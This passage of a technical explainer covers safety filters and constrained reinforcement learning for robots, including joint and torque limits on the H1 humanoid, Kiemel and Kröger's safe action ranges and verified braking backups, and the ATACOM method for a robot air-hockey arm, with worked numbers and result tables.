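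Velocity violations fell by about a quarter with the torque version of the filter and rose by about a quarter with the acceleration version. If each run lasted a minute, as in the paper's related test of torque errors, there were about 63 violations without the filter, 48 with the torque version and 79 with the acceleration version. Violations tend to cluster, so differences of this size could easily be chance, and the experiment gives no good evidence that the filter reduced velocity violations on the humanoid.

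Like the costs in Safety Gym, these rates also take no account of how severe each violation was.

### When the program has no solution

Muraccioli and colleagues ran their riskier tests in simulation. In one, they commanded high speeds on flat ground, using a policy trained with smaller margins between the ankles. A trial ended when the robot fell or exceeded a limit by a set amount, or after 60 seconds. Without the filter, every trial ended in a violation, 84% of them at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall, and the median trial length rose from 2.6 seconds to about 3.

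A fall can also break a robot or hurt someone nearby. The filter protected the joints but had no constraint against falling, so balance depended on the policy alone.

On uneven ground, the program had no solution about 5% of the time in the torque version and 11% in the acceleration version. When this happened, the filter either damped the joints to slow them down or temporarily passed on the policy's own command with the torque clipped. Neither fallback guarantees that the robot stays within its position or velocity limits.

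Falls ended 42% to 53% of the filtered trials on this terrain. No trial with the damping fallback reached the time limit, which implies that about half of those trials still ended in a violation. These trials ran in a simulator, where the filter's model of the robot was nearly exact, so the zeros in the table depend on easy ground as well as a good model.

### Why the real robot still exceeded its speed limits

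The filter assumes that the robot will accelerate as requested. Suppose the real acceleration can exceed the requested one by up to δ (here an acceleration error, in rad/s²). The speed then obeys

dv/dt ≤ λ · (v_max − v) + δ.

The right-hand side reaches zero when v = v_max + δ/λ, so a joint that starts within its limit can overshoot it by at most δ/λ. With λ = 10 and an error of δ = 2 rad/s², the overshoot is at most 0.2 rad/s. The corresponding overshoot for the position limit is 4ζ²δ/λ², or 0.08 rad with ζ = 1.

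A larger λ makes both overshoots smaller, but it also lets the joint approach its limit faster and brake later. The bound is useful only if δ is known. Muraccioli and colleagues identify several sources of error but give no measured value of δ for the H1.

The first is the robot's mass, which the manufacturer's model of the H1 understated by more than 8 kg, or over 10% of the body's mass. The researchers added known masses until the model fitted better, but say it remained imperfect. For example, if the filter assumes an inertia of 1 kg·m² for a joint whose true inertia is 1.1 kg·m², a torque meant to slow the joint by 5 rad/s² slows it by only about 4.55 rad/s². With λ = 10, this error of about 0.45 rad/s² allows an overshoot of about 0.045 rad/s.

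In simulation, the acceleration version of the filter stayed 14% closer to the policy's intended accelerations than the torque version did. On the real robot, where the model is inexact, it stayed only 0.9% closer. The acceleration version uses the model to define both its goal and its limits, so errors in the model affect both.

To correct for such errors, the filter estimates the outside forces on the robot by comparing its expected and actual motion. The estimate includes the effects of errors in the model, but it responds gradually, so it lags when a foot strikes the ground and the force changes within milliseconds. The H1 has no force sensors, so the researchers inferred the load on each foot from the estimated torque at the knee. They say the lag at impact likely contributed to the velocity violations.

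An acceleration error of 200 rad/s² would allow a speed overshoot of 20 rad/s if it continued, but over 5 milliseconds it adds at most about 1 rad/s. That would still be enough to make many joints exceed their speed limits.

The third source is the motor interface. The Kinova accepts torque commands directly, but the H1 accepts only target positions. The filter therefore has to work backwards to the target that should produce the torque it wants:

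q_cmd = q + (τ + K_d · v) / K_p.

The conversion is exact only at the moment of calculation. The filter updates the target 400 times a second, so a joint moving at 1 rad/s travels 0.0025 rad between updates. With a stiffness of 200 newton metres per radian, that movement changes the torque by 0.5 newton metres without a new command from the filter. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) uses the same kind of conversion on a Unitree G1 and describes it as a concession to the robot's interface.

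The fourth is the control rate. The Kinova's filter ran 1,000 times a second, but updating the H1 more than 400 times a second caused delays in its software. At 400 updates a second, a disturbance that accelerates a joint at 100 rad/s² raises its speed by 0.25 rad/s before the filter can respond.

Longer delays can put the limits in conflict. With a 20-millisecond delay, the joint in the earlier example, moving at 1 rad/s, would travel another 0.02 rad before it started to brake. It would then be 0.18 rad from its limit, where the condition requires 5.5 rad/s² instead of 5. If 5 is the most its motor can deliver, the program has no solution, although the joint could still stop in time. Moving the limit 0.02 rad inwards would compensate at this speed, but at 5 rad/s the joint would travel 0.1 rad during the same delay.

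Muraccioli and colleagues didn't vary these sources one at a time, so their experiments don't show how much each contributed. The Kinova had no violations with the filter, but it also had direct torque control, a faster filter, a fixed base and no footfalls.

### Torque limits that change with speed and heat

The filter gives each motor a constant torque limit, but a real motor can't deliver full torque at every speed. As it spins faster, it generates a voltage that opposes the supply, leaving less to drive current through the windings. Olsen and Alexis (2026), in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, model this for Olympus, a jumping robot designed for Mars. Full torque is available up to a cut-off speed, then it falls in a straight line to zero at the speed the motor reaches with no load:

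τ_max(v) = τ_max · (1 − (v − v_cut) / (v_no-load − v_cut)).

The larger motors on Olympus produce at most 24.8 newton metres. If the cut-off speed were 10 rad/s and the no-load speed 30 rad/s, only half that torque would be available at 20 rad/s. A filter that used the full torque as its limit when braking the joint would find a solution the motor couldn't carry out.

Even this formula is a simplification. According to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), simple motor models are acceptable at low to moderate speeds but overestimate the available torque when a robot runs fast for a sustained period. *ZEST* (2026) reports that motors produce less torque per ampere at high currents. Spot, a four-legged robot, could do repeated backflips only after the researchers included a more accurate model of its motors and power system.

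In some joints the limit also depends on the pose. Two motors drive the ankle of the Atlas humanoid through a linkage, so the torque available in one direction depends on the ankle's angles and on the torque in the other direction. A fixed limit for each direction would be safe, but *ZEST* found that it significantly underestimates the torque the ankle can produce.

The torque a motor can safely produce also depends on how much it has already heated up. The heat produced in its windings grows with the square of the torque, so spending half the time at 20 newton metres and half at zero produces twice as much heat as a steady 10. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree A1 walk with a 3 kg load. With an ordinary policy, the robot triggered its overheating protection within about 7 minutes. With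 a policy that received the motor temperatures as input and had learned to limit them, it walked for more than 27 minutes without interruption.

A robot can't easily learn to avoid overheating its motors from experience alone. At 50 decisions a second and with a discount factor of 0.99, a shutdown 7 minutes away is 21,000 steps in the future and has practically no effect on what the policy learns now. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) get around this in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* by calculating the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. They penalise high predicted temperatures, and the prediction responds to a change of gait within a single cycle of steps. Their thermal model predicted the motor temperatures of a Unitree Go2 with an average error below 1 °C.

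The H1 filter does not limit motor temperature, and runs of about a minute would be unlikely to reveal overheating. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hip motors reached their overheating threshold of 85 °C under the manufacturer's controller. Torque is also hard to check on a real robot. The torques recorded in that study were the motor controller's estimates rather than measurements.

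These effects can also be learned from the robot instead of worked out from theory. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with actuators that are very hard to model. The researchers recorded commands and the resulting torques on the real robot and trained a neural network to predict the torques from the commands. They used this network for each of the 12 joints in the simulator. The policy they trained there ran on the real robot and beat its previous speed record by 25%.

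The ANYmal approach needs torque measurements, which many robots can't provide. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) instead fits a physical model of the actuators, using about 20 seconds of joint-angle data recorded with the legs in the air. This model performed about as well as the ANYmal network. Policies trained with no actuator model could fail on the real robots even at low speeds.

### Filtering during simulated training

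Muraccioli and colleagues added their filter after training. They suggest that using it during training could restrict exploration too much, but leave the question open. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) had already tried a simpler filter during simulated training, with a penalty whenever the filter intervened.

Their filter controls the robot's speed, and h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The robot may approach the obstacle at no more than α · h. With α = 2 and a gap of 0.5 metres, the limit is 1 m/s. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.5 m/s towards the obstacle, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so the policy learns to output safe speeds itself.

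Yang and colleagues tested each part separately on a simple navigation task, in which a disc had to cross a cluttered floor. The table shows how often the disc reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

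Without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with no protection. The filter had corrected its mistakes without penalizing them, so training did not teach it to avoid obstacles. Almost all the safety that remained without the filter came from the penalty, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is too small to be meaningful with 1,000 layouts. The gap widened to about 4 percentage points when the researchers added random errors to the disc's motion.

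The filter helped most during training, which converged faster and avoided violations in this task. After training, it also cut the best policy's failure rate from 7.3% to 1%.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless ran their G1 humanoid without a filter, arguing that noisy sensors and limited computing power make one hard to use on a real humanoid. The robot, which had learned entirely in simulation, steered around obstacles even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the filter and penalty failed to climb.

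The H1 experiments weaken the argument about computing power, because the filter used less than 15% of the time available in each cycle. The argument about noise is stronger, because the filter did little to enforce the speed limits. But a policy without a filter offers no guarantee. In simulated tests by Morton and colleagues, a humanoid policy told to cross the robot's arms made them collide, and this could happen even when the motion it was copying was collision-free. They conclude that a filter is needed after training, even for limits known during training.

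A filter can also ruin learning if it is too strict. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with a filter whose model came from data. A Koopman model predicts complicated motion with linear equations by adding extra features to the state. Because the predictions are imperfect, the filter adds a margin ρ that covers 95% of the errors seen in a separate set of data:

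h_next ≥ (1 − η) · h + ρ.

A smaller η makes the rule stricter. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with a limit on its forward speed, ρ was about 0.7. If the robot is 1 unit below the speed limit, h = 1. With η = 0.9, h must be at least 0.8 after the next step, which leaves some room to speed up. With η = 0.7 the minimum is about 1, and with η = 0.5 it is 1.2, so the robot has to slow down.

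| Training on Walker | Return | Steps over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,803 | 77.8% |
| Filter, η = 0.9 | 2,607 | 37.0% |
| Filter, η = 0.7 | about 26 | 6.7% |
| Filter, η = 0.5 | 3,405 | 84.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 2,801 | 3.3% |

At η = 0.7 the filter overrode the policy at 85% of steps, and the robot never learned to walk properly. Its violation rate was low mostly because it hardly moved. At η = 0.5 the rule was impossible to satisfy at most steps. The filter relaxes the rule in such cases, so the robot learned to run almost as if there were no filter. Kushwaha and Biron trained only once at each setting, so the exact numbers may not be reliable, but the explanation fits the arithmetic.

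The Lagrangian method was much safer than any setting of the filter that let the robot walk. Although a filter checks every action and the Lagrangian method limits only the average cost, the filter's checks are only as accurate as its model's predictions. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the large prediction errors to the feet hitting the ground, which also caused problems for the estimator on the H1.

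The filter worked well where the model was accurate. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, ρ was only 0.0009. The final policy always kept the cart within the permitted stretch of track and performed as well as a policy trained without constraints. But the cart appears to have left that stretch early in training, because the lowest value of h in each episode was not positive at first and became so during the first 20,000 steps. The model was also learned from 10,000 steps of random actions, taken before there was a filter to check them.

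## Industrial arms: keeping every exploratory motion within joint and torque limits

Sometimes no torque could satisfy all the limits that the filter on the H1 enforced. A method for industrial arms avoids this by restricting the policy to accelerations that leave the arm a safe way to continue. Jonas Kiemel and Torsten Kröger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology introduced it in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, which covers limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. They later extended it to torque limits and collision avoidance.

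### An action range without unsafe actions

At each decision, the policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for every joint. The method calculates the lowest and highest accelerations, a_min and a_max, that leave the joint able to respect its limits at all later times. It then places m within that range:

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 · (a_max − a_min).

Suppose a joint has a position limit of 1.0 rad and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 rad/s², ignoring jerk for now. It is at 0.80 rad, moving towards the limit at 1.0 rad/s, and the policy makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If the joint accelerates at a until the next decision, it will then be at 0.90 + 0.005a rad and moving at 1.0 + 0.1a rad/s. It can still stop in time if

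(1.0 + 0.1a)² / (2 × 5) ≤ 0.10 − 0.005a,

which simplifies to a · (a + 25) ≤ 0. The largest permitted acceleration is therefore exactly 0, and the outputs from −1 to 1 map to accelerations from −5 to 0. No random output can break the limit.

The table shows what happens if the policy outputs 1 every time, always asking for the highest acceleration.

| Time (s) | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Permitted acceleration (rad/s²) |
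|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | −5 to 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | −5 only |
| 0.2 | 0.975 | 0.5 | −5 only |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 | −5 to 0 |

For two decisions, the range shrinks to a single value, so the policy has no influence. The joint then stops exactly at its limit.

Without this look-ahead, the joint would hit its limit. At 0.80 rad the joint needs 0.1 rad to stop and has 0.2 rad left, so a rule that checked only the present state would allow full acceleration. After 0.1 seconds the joint would be at 0.925 rad and moving at 1.5 rad/s, and even with full braking it would hit the limit at about 1.2 rad/s. Kiemel and Kröger found a similar fault in Reflexxes, an established library for generating robot motions, when they applied it to this problem. Reflexxes assumes that the acceleration can change at any moment. It worked almost perfectly with 300 decisions a second, but with 10 it exceeded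 both the position and the velocity limits.

When jerk is limited, the method finds the acceleration from which the joint, if it then brakes as hard as its limits permit, stops exactly at the end of its travel. It adjusts the braking phases to start and end at decision times, because the policy can't intervene between those times. It repeats the calculation for each kind of limit and keeps the most restrictive result. This takes 111 microseconds per joint, or less than a millisecond for a seven-joint arm.

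A more common approach is projection, in which a filter like the H1's replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as widely used. In the example above, projection would turn every proposed acceleration between 0 and 5 into 0. Half of the policy's outputs would then have the same effect, so the learning program couldn't rank them. Rescaling the range avoids this, but the same output then produces different accelerations in different states, so the policy needs each joint's position, speed and acceleration as inputs.

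### Exploration noise and jerk

Gear teeth fit together with a small gap, so when the torque reverses, they cross the gap and strike each other on the opposite side. If a policy's output is close to zero and the program adds independent random noise at each step, the command changes sign at about half of the steps, which is about 10 times a second at 20 decisions a second and 120 times a second at 240. Independent noise also contains all frequencies up to half the decision rate, which may include those at which the arm naturally vibrates. According to *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, unbounded jerk excites these vibrations and shortens the life of the joints.

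One remedy is to let the noise n change gradually:

n_next = 0.9 · n + 0.436 · ε,

where ε is a fresh random number at each step. The factor 0.436 keeps the overall spread of the noise the same. The sign now changes at only about 14% of steps, and the typical jump between steps is about a third as large.

A jerk limit rules out large jumps in the planned acceleration, whereas smooth noise only makes them rare. With a limit of 50 rad/s³ and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the acceleration can change by at most 5 rad/s² between decisions, so going from full acceleration to full braking takes at least 0.2 seconds. An untrained policy can still swing the arm back and forth continually within the limit, so it makes sense to use smooth noise as well.

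Independent noise also explores poorly at high decision rates, because successive random commands largely cancel out. In Kiemel and Kröger's simulations, random outputs moved the joints at an average of 43% of their maximum speed with 20 decisions a second, but only 21% with 240.

### Comparison with penalties

Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated KUKA iiwa, a seven-joint arm, to move all its joints as fast as possible. The best policy swings each joint from one end of its travel to the other. They compared the safe range with two penalties in the reward. The hard penalty sets the reward to zero when a joint exceeds a position or velocity limit. The soft penalty gradually reduces the reward once a joint passes 50% of its limit. The table gives each trained policy's results over 1,000 five-second episodes.

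| Method | Decisions per second | Average speed (fraction of limit) | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 240 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Hard penalty | 240 | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| Safe range | 20 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 0.58 | 41.5% |

Using the safe range was both faster and safer. This task exaggerates its speed advantage because the highest rewards lie right at the limits, and penalties discourage the robot from going there. The difference would probably be small on a task that kept the joints near the middle of their travel.

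In a second task, the arm had to roughly follow a path while keeping a ball near its starting point on a plate. It succeeded in 99.4% of simulated episodes at 20 decisions a second, but in 0.5% at 240 and in none at 2.5. At 2.5 decisions a second, the ball rolls away between decisions. At 240 a second, the arm's controller smooths out the rapid changes in the command, so the arm follows them poorly and the effect of any single decision is hard to detect.

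The researchers then ran the 20-decision policy on a real arm without further training. Their video shows the policy working, but they report no success rate on the real arm.

As far as joint limits are concerned, the safe range would have allowed the arm to learn on hardware, but the amount of data required was an obstacle. Training on the speed task took at least 48,900 five-second episodes, or 68 hours of continuous motion. Ibarz and colleagues report that real robots have learned simple tasks such as opening a door in 2 to 4 hours. Those robots used algorithms that reuse old experience, while algorithms like PPO, which Kiemel and Kröger used, can need about ten times as many samples.

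### A verified way to stop

Position, velocity, acceleration and jerk limits apply to each joint separately, but checking torque limits and collisions involves the whole arm. The torque a joint needs also depends on the direction of motion. Suppose a horizontal link has an inertia of 2 kg·m² and needs 30 newton metres to hold it against gravity. Decelerating it at 5 rad/s² takes 30 − 10 = 20 newton metres if it is rising and 30 + 10 = 40 if it is falling. A motor limited to 35 newton metres could decelerate the link at that rate on the way up but not on the way down, even if the joint's acceleration limits allow 5 rad/s² in both directions.

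Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, therefore test each motion in a simulator just before the arm makes it. At every decision, the program takes these steps:

1. Convert the policy's output into an acceleration within the safe range.
2. Add a braking motion that brings every joint to rest after the next 0.1 seconds.
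3. Simulate the whole sequence and check the torques, along with the distances between arms and obstacles.
4. If everything is within limits, run the next 0.1 seconds as proposed and store the braking motion. Otherwise, run the next part of the braking motion stored earlier.

For example, a hand is 10 cm above a table and moving down at 0.4 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², and the program requires it to stay at least 1 cm from the table. If the policy proposes to continue at the same speed for 0.1 seconds, the hand would be at 6 cm and could then stop within 4 cm, at a height of 2 cm, so the program accepts. If the policy then proposes the same again, the hand would be at 2 cm and still need 4 cm to stop, so the program rejects the proposal and starts the stored braking motion, which ends at 2 cm.

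The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts at rest in a safe position, and staying there is its first backup. Suppose it has a verified backup at some decision. If the program accepts the proposed motion, the braking motion that follows it becomes the backup for the next decision. If the program rejects the proposed motion, the robot runs the first part of its existing backup, and the remainder is still a verified way to stop. Either way, the robot has a verified backup at the next decision, and therefore at every later one.

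This argument holds however the policy chooses its actions, so it applies from the first random motion of training. The backup could be an evasive motion instead of a straight stop, provided it passes the same check and ends where the robot can safely stay.

Control engineers now call this general approach model predictive shielding. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that nobody has to prove in advance that the backup works everywhere, because the program tests it at each decision. However, simulating the backup takes time, and a policy trained without the check may trigger the backup often. The check also rejects some safe motions because the backup it tests would lead to a collision that a different backup would have avoided.

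### Tests with up to four arms

Kiemel and Kröger trained simulated arms to reach as many randomly placed targets as possible in eight seconds. The simulated robots included a single industrial arm, the two-armed humanoid ARMAR-6, and a version of ARMAR-6 with four arms. The table shows results over 900 episodes for policies that had to use a robot's arms in turn, one for each target. The single industrial arm had to reach every target.

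| Robot | Joints | Targets reached, untrained | Targets reached, trained | Decisions replaced by braking, trained | Closest distance, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One industrial arm | 7 | 0.06 | 8.90 | 1.6% | 0.88 cm |
| Two industrial arms | 14 | 0.04 | 8.43 | 2.3% | 0.65 cm |
| Three industrial arms | 21 | 0.04 | 5.07 | 5.1% | 0.71 cm |
| ARMAR-6, two arms | 17 | 0.02 | 12.40 | 1.7% | 0.62 cm |
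| ARMAR-6, four arms | 33 | 0.03 | 5.53 | 7.4% | 0.38 cm |

There were no collisions, including with untrained policies. Without the check, an untrained policy on the two-armed ARMAR-6 collided in 75% of episodes.

The check reduced the number of targets reached. When each arm of ARMAR-6 had its own target, a policy trained and tested without the check reached 18.6 targets but collided in 65% of episodes. Adding the check only for the test eliminated the collisions, but the policy reached 14.9 targets and braked at 23% of decisions. With the check in training as well, it reached 16.1 targets and braked at only 9% of decisions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig observe in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025) that adding a filter after training often degrades performance in this way. Yang and colleagues' disc also benefited from filtered training, though mostly when the filter was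 combined with a penalty. Kiemel and Kröger's reward also included a penalty for coming close to a collision.

For the torque tests, the researchers lowered the torque limits of the industrial arms by 40%. With only the collision check, a single arm exceeded a torque limit in 52% of episodes and a pair of arms in 84%. Adding the torque check eliminated these violations but reduced the number of targets reached from 8.9 to 8.2 for the single arm and from 8.4 to 6.2 for the pair.

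For an eight-second episode with both checks, computation took at most 1.6 seconds for one industrial arm, 4.2 for ARMAR-6 and 12.9 for the four-armed version. Computation for the four-armed version was too slow for real-time use. With the collision check alone it took 7.8 seconds, less than the length of the episode, but some single decisions took longer than the 0.1 seconds available. Checking distances less often would save time but require a larger safety margin.

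Kiemel and Kröger also ran a trained policy on a real KUKA iiwa, with the checks running during the motion. After training, they turned a monitor in front of the arm to block a target. The policy had no input describing obstacles and still headed for the target, but the checks stopped the arm before it reached the monitor. This shows that the system can run on hardware, but they report no violation counts from the real arm, so the zero counts come from simulation.

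### Where the guarantee could fail

In the simulated tests, the check used a nearly perfect model of the robot. The 900 episodes without a collision amount to only two hours of motion, and they can't by themselves rule out a collision rate of about 1 in 300 episodes. The guarantee rests mainly on the induction, which holds only if its assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the arm follows the planned motion accurately, since the check applies to the plan. The closest distances in the table show that even a simulated arm deviates. The required distance was 1 cm, but every robot came closer, and in one set of tests the four-armed robot came within 0.19 cm of a collision. According to Kiemel and Kröger, this happened because the actual motion differed slightly from the plan and because the program checked distances only 100 times a second. If two arms sweep past each other at a combined speed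 of 2 m/s, a 1 cm gap can close and reopen between two checks. On a real arm that reaches 0.8 metres, an error of 0.01 rad at the shoulder moves the hand by 8 mm, which is most of the 1 cm margin.

The program also has to know the position and shape of every obstacle. Turning the monitor was safe only because the simulator had its new position. The guarantee covers fixed obstacles and other arms under the same controller, but not people. Stopping the arm doesn't prevent a collision if something else keeps moving towards it, so Kiemel and Kröger suggest using virtual walls to keep the arm out of areas where that could happen.

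The torque check relies on the simulator's model of the arm. If the arm holds a 2 kg object 0.8 metres from the shoulder and the simulator doesn't include it, gravity adds about 16 newton metres to the shoulder torque. Accelerating the object upwards at 5 rad/s² adds another 6. The researchers recommend measuring the arm's masses and inertias more accurately and setting the limits below the manufacturer's values. The margin has to cover the whole torque error, because a motor without enough torque can't follow the braking motion, and then the collision guarantee fails too.

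Frequent braking can also be a problem. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that safety mechanisms can cause sudden braking or high torques, which strain the hardware, and that recovering from a full stop can take a long time. Kiemel and Kröger limit the jerk and acceleration of the braking motion, which should make it gentler.

### Learning on hardware inside a precomputed set

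Simulating a backup at every decision is often too slow for robots with fast control loops. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) do the calculation before learning starts. Model predictive control uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands, runs the first one and then plans again. They use it to find every combination of state and command that keeps the system in its safe set. For the joint at 0.80 rad and 1.0 rad/s, the safe commands would be accelerations from −5 to 0.

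During learning, every command passes through a projection filter. Schäfer and colleagues tested this on a one-joint laboratory device, with learning done on the hardware itself. They report that it explored successfully and settled on a stable policy. The filter's precomputed set still depends on a mathematical model of the device, so any error in the model affects every decision that uses the set.

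As with a grid of safe states, the number of combinations grows too fast with each added joint for this calculation to work on a whole arm. With 100 values each for position, speed and command, one joint has a million combinations, and at a millisecond per combination the calculation takes about 17 minutes. Seven joints have 21 of these quantities. Even with 10 values for each, which is too coarse to be useful, the calculation would take 32 billion years.

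If the joints had only position, velocity and acceleration limits, seven separate sets, one per joint, would be enough, and calculating them would take about two hours. Kiemel and Kröger's acceleration range takes little computation because it relies on this independence between joints. With torque limits and collisions, whether a command is safe for one joint depends on what the other six are doing.

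*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) replaces the table with a search for a safe continuation during operation. The search can find an evasive motion rather than relying on a fixed braking motion, but the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at each decision.

Another option is to train a neural network to recognise safe states and commands, as *FAITH* (2026) does for systems with many dimensions. Safety is then guaranteed only to the extent that the network is accurate. Lunardi and colleagues explain that even an approximation that contains only safe states can lose the guarantee, because a controller may be unable to keep the robot inside it. For example, the state at 0.80 rad and 1.0 rad/s is safe, but no controller can stay in a set containing only that state, because the joint is moving. They propose sets that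 the robot may leave for a limited number of steps before returning. Their controllers, which plan by optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, violated fewer constraints than existing methods on a simulated six-joint arm. They also ran one on a real arm.

A learned backup policy can cover nearly all of the largest possible safe set, at least where researchers can calculate that set for comparison. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a backup policy for a simulated vehicle and compared it with a numerical solution on a 256-by-241 grid, which covered two variables at a fixed speed. The backup worked from 98% of the safe points. A similar grid for a seven-joint arm is infeasible to compute, so nobody can measure in the same way how much of an arm's safe set a backup misses.

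## Robot air hockey: learning on a real arm next to a table

A seven-joint arm has too many combinations of position and speed for a precomputed safe set, so a robot that learns on hardware needs a rule it can evaluate at every decision. Puze Liu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed such a rule and used it to let a KUKA iiwa, the arm in Kiemel and Kröger's experiments, practise air hockey on a real table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025, reports about 24 hours of learning on the arm itself.

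### The arm, the table and the limits

In air hockey, players use a mallet to hit a puck that floats on a cushion of air. The robot carries the mallet on a rod. The puck starts at a random position, and the robot has to hit it into the opposite goal. The reward increases as the mallet approaches the puck and as the puck moves faster, and the robot earns more for scoring. The policy chooses a speed for each of the seven joints 50 times a second.

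To hit the puck without damaging anything, the mallet has to slide at table height within the table's edges, while the rest of the arm stays clear of the surface. Liu and his colleagues express this as 21 constraints. A competition they organised in 2023 with the same type of arm also had 14 limits on joint speed. The table shows the sizes that *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) gives for the competition.

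| Limit | Number of constraints | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 14 | ±120° to ±175°, depending on the joint |
| Joint speed | 14 | 75 to 135 degrees a second, in both directions |
| Mallet height | 2 | Within 2 cm of table height |
| Mallet position on the table | 3 | Inside both side edges and the robot's own end |
| Height of elbow and wrist | 2 | At least 25 cm, about 8.5 cm above table height |

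Exploration is more likely to break the height limit than any other. If the mallet is 0.8 metres from the shoulder and the shoulder turns downwards at its top speed of about 1.5 rad/s, the mallet drops at 1.2 m/s. It would leave the 2 cm band in 17 milliseconds, before the policy's next decision. To move the mallet fast across the table, the arm has to turn several joints together so that their effects on the height cancel out. Random noise on each joint would almost never do that.

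### Moving along a surface

Liu and colleagues call their method ATACOM, for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Its tangent space at a point is the set of directions that run along the manifold at that point.

The simplest example is a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at x = 1 metre and can set its own speed u. ATACOM takes five steps:

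1. Write the limit as an inequality, x − 1 ≤ 0.
2. Add a *slack variable* μ, which can't be negative, to turn the inequality into an equation, x − 1 + μ = 0. Here μ is the distance left to the wall. The pairs (x, μ) that satisfy the equation form a line, which is the manifold.
3. Give the slack variable its own imaginary command w, so that μ changes at the rate βμ · w. The positive constant β is a setting, and because of the factor μ, the slack changes ever more slowly as it approaches zero.
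4. Find the pairs of commands that keep the robot on the line. They satisfy u + βμ · w = 0.
5. Let the policy's output a set only how far to move in that direction. The real command is then u = a · βμ / √(1 + (βμ)²).

The table shows how fast the robot moves if the policy always outputs 1 m/s towards the wall.

| Distance to the wall | Speed with β = 1 | Speed with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.71 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
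| 0.5 m | 0.45 m/s | 0.98 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.01 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

As the robot approaches the wall, the same policy output moves it more and more slowly, and its speed would reach zero only at the wall. As long as the robot adjusts its speed continuously, it never reaches the wall, whatever the policy outputs. If it could also move sideways, its speed parallel to the wall would stay the same.

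The calculation for the arm has the same form but uses matrices. 21 equations restrict the 7 joint speeds and 21 imaginary commands, which leaves 7 free directions, so the policy still outputs 7 numbers. Most of these directions combine several joints, and near the edge of the height band, the combinations keep the mallet almost level.

Suppose a filter with a control barrier function, like the one on the H1, lets the robot approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s for each metre of distance. In the same situation, 0.5 metres from the wall, it would reduce outputs of 0.6 and 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s, and the learning program couldn't distinguish them. ATACOM with β = 1 reduces them to 0.27 and 0.45 m/s. However, it also slows an output of 0.3 m/s to 0.13 m/s, whereas the filter would leave that output unchanged.

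A large β avoids most of this slowing but leaves less time to react. With β = 100, a robot 1 cm from the wall still moves at 0.71 m/s. At 50 decisions a second, it would travel 1.4 cm before its next decision and end up 4 mm past the wall.

A larger β also requires harder braking. With a constant output of 1 m/s, the robot has to decelerate at up to 3.2 m/s² when β is 10 and up to 32 m/s² when β is 100. The basic method assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Liu and colleagues give a version for robots that control acceleration, which includes the speed in each position constraint, much like the position rule on the H1. They still describe designing constraints that respect actuator limits as an open problem.

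### Errors and the bound on violations

A tangent direction matches a curved surface only at the point where it is calculated, so a straight step along it leaves the surface. Robohub uses the analogy of a point moving on a sphere. If the sphere has a radius of 1 metre, a 10 cm step along the tangent ends 5 mm above the surface. A 5 cm step ends about 1.25 mm above it, so two of these steps produce half the error of one 10 cm step. The arm has the same problem because the mallet's height is a curved function of the joint angles, so more frequent decisions reduce the violations but don't eliminate them.

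To correct such errors, ATACOM adds two terms to the command:

(u, w) = −J⁺ · ψ − λ · J⁺ · c + B · a.

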